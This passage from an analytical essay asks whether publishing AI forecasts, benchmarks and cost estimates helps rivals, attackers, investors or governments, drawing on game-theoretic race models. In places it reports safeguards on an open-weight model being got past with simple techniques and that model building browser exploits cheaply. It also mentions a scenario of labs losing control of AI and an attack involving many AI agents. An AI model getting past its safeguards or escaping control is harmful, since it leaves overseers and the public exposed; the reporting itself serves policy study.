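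### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports.

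Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported the weaknesses to the government. The companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries, and they named no affected algorithm.

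A rival still learns more from the statement than that AI can find such weaknesses. Two companies succeeded independently, so neither result is likely to have been a fluke. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the rival doesn't need to look for mistakes in anyone's software. It can also leave out the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to withstand attack by quantum computers, because the weaknesses don't affect them.

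But defenders need much of the same information. A bank needs to know which replacement is safe before it changes its encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and brought their own transitions forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Three months earlier, in September, Pimpale (2026) had publicly warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI might break it. An organisation deciding whether to pay to replace its encryption early faces the same kind of calculation as the firm with the $100 million project. The forecast could persuade those already close to acting, but the December announcements gave everyone a much stronger reason to act.

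The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports responsible disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to prepare, but argues against slowing legitimate research. She doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI companies, so she argues that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making them. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), responded to the government's notices. She wrote it the day before the joint statement, which cites it. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

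Her argument is a good reason to look for weaknesses early. It is less helpful in deciding how much to announce, because that depends on how soon others would have looked for the same weaknesses. If an adversary was about to find them anyway, the announcement did little harm and gave defenders a valuable head start, but it may have prompted an adversary with no such plans to begin looking. The two companies' separate discoveries make the first possibility more likely, but both companies are at the frontier, so their discoveries provide little evidence about what a less advanced laboratory would have found.

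### How much of this applies to forecasts

A forecast doesn't prove that anything is possible, so the evidence from Hiroshima, GPT-3 and o1 applies to forecasts only indirectly. OpenAI published scaling laws for language models in January 2020, four months before it announced GPT-3, but those formulas couldn't show what larger models would be able to do. On Cottier's account, DeepMind and Google grasped the value of such models only after they saw GPT-3. That suggests a formula is less persuasive than a working model, though four months gave the two companies little time to act on the formula.

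Much trend research describes existing models, so the developers have already shown that the models' capabilities are possible. A rival can often learn more by using a model than by reading its test score. But using a model doesn't reveal how much compute it took to train, so a rival can learn something new from an estimate of that compute. Some governments hesitated over the atomic bomb partly because they didn't know whether they could afford it. Epoch's estimates help firms judge whether they can afford to build a comparable AI model, and a firm that has just seen a rival succeed may find that more useful than any timeline.

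Occasionally a forecast is enough without any demonstration. In July 1941 a British committee's MAUD report predicted that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb as powerful as 3,600 tons of TNT. According to Ord, the head of the American programme filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, then flew to the United States and explained the results to his fellow physicist Ernest Lawrence, and both pressed the case in Washington. The United States went on to spend more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its programme as in the first three. The report had also made the project look much cheaper than it was. The American plants for the uranium bomb eventually cost over 40 times its estimate.

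A Soviet spy sent Moscow a summary of the same report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first learned of its contents. The German army was then advancing through the Soviet Union, and the government had already given its nuclear work a much lower priority. In 1943 the Soviet programme still had only about 20 scientists.

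## Who learns anything new from public forecasts

A forecast can change what happens only if it changes a belief that someone's decision depends on. For example, the firm considering a $100 million project would change its decision because of a forecast only if it was already close to investing.

A public forecast can also change what readers believe about other people. A fund manager who has followed AI for years may learn nothing about the technology from a popular chart, but may realise that other fund managers have now seen it, and so may buy before they do.

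The evidence that forecasts matter is usually that someone cited one, which shows only that the person had heard of it. Influence is harder to establish, because that requires identifying a particular decision and giving some reason to think it would have gone differently without the forecast.

### What frontier developers don't already know

Frontier developers know how much compute each of their training runs used, what it cost, and how well their unreleased models perform. Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra was new information to almost everyone except Google. Developers know less about each other, though they can test a competitor's model as soon as it goes on sale.

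AI companies still seem to want outside research. Epoch AI's *For press* page lists Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its collaborators. The major AI companies give METR free computing credits in exchange for help with testing, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. OpenAI went further and hired a forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that the company recruited Daniel Kokotajlo to its policy team a year after he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 online forecast that held up well. He could speculate less in public while he worked there, so outsiders got less of his judgement than OpenAI did.

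None of this shows that a frontier developer learned the pace of AI progress from an outsider. A developer may want METR's tests because customers trust an independent result more. The New York Times article also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores. If so, the chart affects both companies because they know investors and customers are watching it, even if they learn nothing from it about their own models.

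Companies with better data can also draw the wrong conclusion from it. According to Cottier, DeepMind and Google underrated models like GPT-3. This could happen again with a new training method, because a company's records cover only the methods it has tried.

Public data might occasionally alert a company to such a mistake. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's updated figures, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. A company that had neglected reinforcement learning could have taken the faster trend as a warning. But OpenAI's release of o1 in 2024 would have been a better and earlier warning, because a trend becomes visible only after several models.

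*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* mentions continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training, as a possible next breakthrough, and adds that such advances are hard to anticipate. A curve fitted to past models can't reveal such an advance before somebody builds it, but a scaling law might. If researchers published good evidence that some neglected method improves predictably with more compute, a large company could start using it immediately. Frontier developers probably have the most to learn from this kind of trend research.

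### Followers and the falling cost of training

Followers already have published papers and can use their rivals' products. Cottier found that the cost of compute was their biggest obstacle, so a forecast is most useful to them when it shows roughly when they will be able to afford a given model.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains how falling costs help followers and leaders at the same time. Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms provide more performance per operation. As a result, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the "access effect"). A given budget also buys better performance, so the developers who spend the most move ahead again (the "performance effect").

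Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together those rates would halve the cost of reaching a given accuracy about every six and a half months. If they also held for language models, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $28 million in a year and $8 million in two years. A firm with $10 million could afford it after about 22 months, and a research group with $1 million after a little over three and a half years. But by the time the $10 million firm caught up, a leader still spending $100 million could train a model that would cost $1 billion today.

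This is only a rough guide, but one example from language models comes close to it. In 2022, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 training cost.

A follower that believes a forecast of falling training costs may decide to wait. If the same model will cost a quarter as much to train next year, a firm with no hope of leading has a good reason not to train it now. Waiting would be less attractive to a firm that thought it could win customers by releasing a model early. Critics who worry that trend research speeds up AI seldom consider that forecasts may lead some firms to delay.

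The leader's advantage can also shrink. Pilz and colleagues point out that software for recognising handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which better models added little and smaller developers could catch up. The same may be true of some dangerous abilities, since an attacker who needs one working piece of malware gains little from a model that could write a more elegant one.

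For simplicity, the paper assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. Neither assumption is true in practice. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. In a longer version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) also note that a leader can release a model's parameters so that others avoid the cost of training.

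### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Open-weight models have published parameters, so anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far they lagged behind publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had first matched its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

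These figures depend on when the lag is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because the model stayed the same. Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) based its estimate on a comparison of closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two earlier open-weight models and put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The institute and Epoch used different tests, so their estimates don't show that the lag grew again between July and October.

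Published tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. In April 2026, a METR researcher made a similar point about Chinese models, which he put nine to twelve months behind American ones. The size of the lag matters to a company choosing a model. If time horizons double every four months, a model three months behind can handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader can, while one twelve months behind can handle tasks only an eighth as long.

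All these estimates measure the lag from the day a closed model became publicly available. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models may trail the best existing models by longer than estimated.

### What attackers could use

Someone who can download GLM-5.3 doesn't need a forecast of when such a model will exist. Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong hacking abilities and that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also published an assessment of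 the model's abilities.

Attackers can gain more from a detailed capability evaluation than from a trend. In an October 2026 study listed on its *Open-weight models* page, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker who reads this learns which free model to try, where to look for flaws, and what an attack is likely to cost. Firefox's developers learn that they need to deliver fixes sooner.

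AISI also published the cost of one attempt at its simulated attack on a company network, which was about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures could be new to less skilled attackers, who might never have thought to check, but a skilled attacker could find them out in an afternoon.

Defenders can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to plan. AISI treats it as preparation time, during which organisations with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. If a bank hears in April that a restricted model has a new ability, and knows that open-weight models are six months behind, it should aim to finish its repairs by October. Without an estimate of the lag, it would have to guess the deadline.

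### Investors and METR's chart

Large investors can question company executives and see confidential accounts, while small ones rely mostly on the news. Both can buy or sell within minutes, so financial markets are a good place to look for any large effects of forecasts.

The boldest claims are about METR's time-horizon chart. The New York Times article says that Wall Street investors study the chart closely and that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. It also says that crediting the chart with holding up the global stock market may be only a slight exaggeration. But the article names no investor, company or purchase.

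In *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, a host said that many investment decisions were being based on METR's charts. METR's president, Chris Painter, said that investment firms did not contact it very often, though venture capitalists sometimes did. This is weak evidence against the host's claim, since investors can use the free charts without contacting METR. The closest thing to an example was a Reddit user who saw the latest result, which was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and asked how to invest in OpenAI, a different company.

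Painter thinks METR exists to inform the public, including investors. If AI is going to automate AI research, he would rather all of Wall Street knew than have some people left uninformed because they might invest.

Investors draw some false conclusions from the chart. One of the podcast's hosts at first assumed that Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, could work alone for that long. The figure is actually based on how long tasks take humans, and it is about five times shorter at an 80% success rate. In January, one of the original study's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. Any harm from such misreadings comes from error, so it isn't an information hazard.

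Investors also had other reasons to be optimistic. The podcast began with Anthropic's revenue, which was also rising steeply, and anyone could try the new models. Researchers could separate the chart's influence from these by looking at days when METR published a score well after the model's release. If AI shares moved on those days, as EntreMed's did after an article containing no new findings, the chart would be a plausible cause. If they didn't, investors had probably already learned what they needed from the release.

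### Governments and AI 2027

How much a government learns depends on which officials read the forecast. AISI has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, and in 2025 it measured how far open-weight models lag without publishing the results, so its staff may learn little from an outside estimate. A legislator who votes on laws but deals with AI only once a month may learn a great deal from one.

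Epoch lists the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as a collaborator, which suggests the department found Epoch's work useful but doesn't show what for. Some of Epoch's data would be hard for any single company to collect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Officials deciding on chip export controls would want to know that, though Bogaart and colleagues don't mention any who used it. Compute thresholds are better evidence of use because they appear in the law itself.

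The best-known forecast among politicians is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a small research organisation, published in April 2025. It describes AI companies automating their own research and losing control of the AI that results. JD Vance, the US Vice-President, said in an interview the following month that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

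Some commentators thought this showed that the scenario had failed, since Vance turned at once to competition with China. Others were impressed that a vice-president would consider a pause at all, and pointed out that policymakers in Washington had seen technology as a contest with China long before 2025. Both sides were arguing about one interview answer, and there is no public record of Vance changing a decision after reading AI 2027.

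In September 2026, after years of limited action in Congress, dozens of lawmakers from both parties promoted proposals to regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). The forecast AI 2027 had been public for 17 months by then, but Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, linked lawmakers' alarm to newer warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity.

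Senators could also get information privately. Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for 16 September with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had written an influential forecast of AI timelines in 2020, but *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) introduced her as an investigator of a recent attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

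Two weeks later Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He also described his resignation from OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack, in which about a thousand AI agents took part. His published forecasts were one of several reasons the senators had to listen to him. AI 2027 may have helped make the insiders' later warnings believable, but it had not produced the same reaction by itself.

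### Employers and the general public

Most people have no private source of information about AI. For that reason, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that outsiders learn the most when such information becomes public. Their options for acting on it are more limited. They can change careers, retrain, vote or campaign.

SHRM, an American association for human-resources professionals, lists AI 2027 as a tool for strategic planning, but the listing doesn't mention any employer that changed its plans because of it. The listing also says that the AI Futures Project created the scenario in 2021, three years before that organisation existed, so whoever wrote it may not have examined the scenario closely.

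*AI 2027* certainly led a few people to bet on it, but bets are not the kind of consequence that people worry about. One critic, Jan Kulveit, risked $800 to win $100 by betting that the scenario would be less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* reactions page.

Some people who campaign for a pause in AI development think the public should ignore timelines. They would want a pause whether powerful AI was due in 2028 or 2033, so a new forecast doesn't change what they do. They also complain that people abandon good projects that would take until 2029 in favour of worse ones that finish sooner. Other people's decisions depend more on the date. A student choosing between a two-year and an eight-year course has good reason to care how soon AI may be able to do the work, and so does a charity deciding how quickly to spend its money.

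Many readers also seem to use only the evidence that supports what they already believe, so they learn very little from it. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Sceptics cited the result as proof that the AI boom was mostly hype, while enthusiasts pointed to METR's time-horizon chart. In early 2026 METR estimated that the tools now probably made programmers about 20% faster.

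| Audience | What is new to it | Likely response | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Independent comparisons with rivals; possibly the value of a neglected method | Compete for higher scores; occasionally change research priorities | Moderate that they want the research, weak that it changes what they build |
| Followers | What a model cost to train, and when they could afford one like it | Start a project, wait for prices to fall, or use an open-weight model | Good that costs fall and open-weight models lag by months; weak that forecasts change plans |
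| Investors | A simple picture of progress, and the knowledge that others have seen it | Buy or sell shares; fund data centres | Many general claims, no decision traced to a forecast |
| Governments | Little for specialist institutes, much for most legislators | Hold hearings, plan defences, write rules | Good that officials read forecasts; weak for effects on decisions, except where a law contains a compute figure |
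| Malicious users | Which available models work, on what, and at what price | Try a model or target they had overlooked | No public evidence of a response to AI forecasts |
| General public | How fast AI is advancing and how uncertain experts are | Change career plans, vote, campaign, or carry on as before | Good for attention, little for changed behaviour |

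## What race models say about knowing a rival's capabilities

An AI company may learn little about its own models from public test scores, but it does learn how close its rivals are. Several researchers have used game theory to ask whether that knowledge makes a race for a dangerous technology safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which, unexpectedly, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, not even their own. The paper calls this a special case of an information hazard.

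### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

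Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and skill matters more when µ is larger. A team that abandons all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which is twice the full range of capabilities if µ is 0.5 but only a tenth of it if µ is 10.

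Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choices.

Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en), and teams take full precautions if µ is at least en.

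If each team knows only its own capability x, a strong team will probably win anyway and has little reason to cut corners on safety. A weak team takes more risk because it needs every advantage. In equilibrium, a team's safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the level of enmity between them. The most capable team still wins, so the worst risks come from races in which every team happens to be weak.

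If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ, or let the leader win and get (1 − e)s. It will hold back only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, or keeps full precautions if the gap is at least e. With e = 1, the leader accepts a 20% chance of disaster when the gap is 0.8 and an 80% chance when it is 0.2.

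The table gives the overall probability of disaster for three examples.

| Example | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Three teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

In the top row, teams with no information take full precautions because µ equals en. With private information, each team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the average risk is one-third. With public information, the capability gap is at least 1 in a quarter of races, and the leader is then completely safe. In the other three-quarters, the risk averages 56%, so the overall average is 42%.

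In the middle row, skill matters less and the teams mind losing less. With private information, the winner's capability averages 1/3 and its safety is 22%. With public information, the gap between the teams' capabilities averages 1/6 and the leader's safety is twice the gap, or 33%. Public information is safer here because a second team with low enmity soon gives up, and the leader can see that it doesn't need to cut safety as much. Under the formulas for two teams, public information is riskier than private only if µ is above 1 when e = 1, or above about 1.67 when e = 0.5. So even in the 2013 model, publishing every team's capabilities is not always worse than leaving each team to guess about the others.

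The bottom row shows that an extra competitor can raise the risk more than extra information does. Starting from private information, adding a third team raises the risk from 33% to 50%, while making capabilities public raises it only to 42%. If µ is large enough, however, an extra team lowers the risk under private information, because it becomes less likely that every team is weak. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. A forecast that persuades a new company to enter the race could therefore do more harm than a benchmark that shows existing companies how their capabilities compare.

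### What changes when luck matters

In the 2013 model the higher score always wins, however small the lead, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but gave the weaker side a chance. They considered two states with scores k₁ and k₂, and made the first state's probability of winning logistic:

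P(1 wins) = exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss. A state with a score 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and 98% of the time at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Suppose m = 10, both states are taking full precautions, and one of them cuts its safety by 0.1. If the two are equally capable, the state that cuts safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If it is a full unit behind, its chance rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. To have a real chance, it would have to give up nearly all its precautions, and its victory would then probably be a disaster. Learning the size of the gap therefore makes the race safer if the gap is large and more dangerous if it is small. At m = 1, however, even an equally capable state would gain only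 2.5 percentage points from the cut, which isn't worth a 10% chance of disaster.

Whether publicity helps depends on which effect is stronger. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that private information was riskier than public information when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and that public information was riskier above that. When decisiveness falls, states that know they are level quickly lose their reason to cut corners, while states that can only guess at the gap adjust more slowly. Complete ignorance was never riskier than private information.

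The extra danger from publicity may also be small. With the same enmity and µ, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% whether information is private or public. So in this example, the difference that appears above m = 6 fades again when luck plays no part.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. This assumption fits AI because several companies release powerful models. Each state then gains less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's and neither state knows its own capability, each lowers its safety by up to 45% at an enmity level of 0.9.

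The historical examples in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper are less persuasive than the mathematics. Their example of private information about a large gap is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented a race. Their example of public information about a small gap is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The United States launched its own four months later. But the two episodes involved the same governments in the same years, and both ended in a race, so they can't show that the difference in information mattered.

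### How well the models fit AI trend research

These models apply fairly well to public benchmark scores, which a company can use to compare itself with a rival. They apply poorly to timelines because neither model includes dates, so neither can predict what a company would do if it learned that powerful AI was due in 2029 rather than 2035.

Scaling laws may also raise the risk by informing developers about their own capabilities. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were "effectively ignorant of their own AI-building capabilities", because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. A scaling law removes some of that ignorance by letting a developer estimate what its computing power will achieve. In the top row of the table, learning one's own capability raises the risk from 0% to 33%, a much larger increase than the one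 from making private information public. The leading developers have long had scaling laws of their own, so an outside researcher who publishes another one today can add to this risk only by informing developers who still can't estimate their own capabilities.

Trend research could also make a race look more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging how decisive governments think a race is by how certain they sound about the technology. In their example, the atomic bomb, scientists kept publishing and governments seemed in no hurry to sacrifice safety while estimates of the critical mass still varied enormously. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase the risk needlessly. If they are right, a forecaster who reports honest error bars does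 less harm than one who publishes the same central estimate with false confidence.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to modelling the effect of a timeline. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The choice depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI, and how uncertain the technology is. States that are nearly level tend to race for fear of being overtaken. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational more often, because neither state can be sure that racing would succeed. A forecast would therefore encourage racing if it made superintelligence look certain and encourage a pause if it convinced governments they would lose control of it, and a scenario such as AI 2027 could do both.

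Both older models also fix each side's capability at the start. In practice, a good score can attract investment, which pays for more chips and a better model. It can also change what developers try to build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that a shared benchmark can steer developers towards investing in the same abilities. The race models leave out investors, and they also leave out regulators, who might use the same scores to decide which companies need stricter rules.

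### Are today's AI developers close rivals?

Public measurements suggest that the leading AI companies are close in capability. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one by Raschka's count, and OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest time horizon. The 2013 model predicts that companies this close will take few precautions if enmity between them is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts the same only if a small lead reliably wins the race.

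Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, and both companies found customers, which suggests that a small lead brings little advantage and that the runner-up still benefits. That would change if the first company to automate AI research could pull away from everyone else. Companies that believe it could will behave as if the race were highly decisive, even if they are wrong.

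In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argued that AI companies' behaviour contradicted the 2013 model, because the top laboratories regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety research. This is weak evidence, because a company can spend a lot on safety and still take fewer precautions than it would without a close rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against those that put speed first, and that there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cautioned against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

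Benchmarks can also make rivals look closer or further apart than they are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes between pairs of models. Companies with closed models tended to score higher, and their scores seemed to rise with the number of models they released and the number of contests those models entered. The study also warned that developers might tune their models to the ranking without meaningfully improving them. If this tuning makes two companies look level when they aren't, they might cut corners because they think the race is close.

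An experiment gives some reason to doubt that a large gap makes a race safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. If real companies do the same, showing a laggard how far behind it is could make it more reckless. However, the race was short, the finding came from an exploratory analysis, and players risked only their own losses. In the race models, a disaster hurts everyone, which gives a laggard more reason to let a careful leader win.

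### Races in which companies can respond to each other

In the 2013 and 2023 models, each side chooses its safety level once. Real companies can watch their rivals and respond, and two papers by economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine what happens when they do.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance a technology until they decide to stop for good. Every advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If they see each other's decisions immediately, neither advances past a certain point. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may keep advancing until a disaster happens, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time.

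Faster news can also do harm when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. A firm loses less by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped, so each may wait for the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational enough to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, it is possible that both firms stop at once. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.6 periods, it becomes worthwhile to stop first.

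In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, set out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the fastest speed at which firms can develop AI. Firms can keep pace with it, each knowing that if it speeds up, the other will too. But if a firm keeps each new model private for a time L, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. If g is one half and models stay private for six months, the lead is equivalent to three months of development at full speed.

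The effect of this secrecy depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, the firms race however open they are. If it is high, they can restrain themselves even with long delays in learning about each other's capabilities. At intermediate risk, they can restrain themselves only if the delay is short enough. Even then they may race, because both firms racing is always an equilibrium too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. Public benchmarks mostly can't do this, since they usually cover models that companies have already released.

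Rivals can't learn how to build anything from any of this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers what would happen if companies shared that knowledge too. It models three companies progressing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the companies race, compared with 69 months under a common rule that limits how much computing power each uses for research. If every company immediately published its findings about improving AI, all three would slow to the 69-month pace without a rule, because none could get ahead.

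These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of competition so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to research. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and that publishing would help foreign rivals. Publishing a benchmark score would not slow Gan's companies in the same way, because the leader would keep its lead.

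## Public trend data as a basis for rules and agreements

A common limit like the one in Gan's model works only if the companies count the same thing in the same way, can see each other's counts, and have a good chance of catching anyone who cheats. Trend research provides measures they can use, such as training compute and test scores. This is a reason to publish it even if the companies learn nothing new about AI from it.

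### Two labs that would both rather slow down

Suppose a test shows that the next generation of models would be dangerous, and two labs must each decide whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a lab thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, it expects 4p from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so it slows down only if p is at least two-thirds.

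The test result is private knowledge if each lab ran the test alone and doesn't know whether the other did. A lab will then race if it thinks its rival is only 50% likely to have the result and expects a rival without it to race.

Suppose someone makes the result public by posting it online. Lab A reads it and learns that lab B has read it too. But B thinks there is only an even chance that A has seen it, so B races. A can work this out, so A also races, even though both labs have read the result.

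Common knowledge means that each lab knows the result, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on. The two chief executives could create it by reading out the result together at a press conference. The labs might still race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, but each would now have a reason to expect restraint from the other.

A chart that the whole industry discusses comes close to common knowledge. That can also start a rush among investors.

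### Compute thresholds in law

Trend data has entered the law mainly through compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission powers to enforce them from August 2026. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

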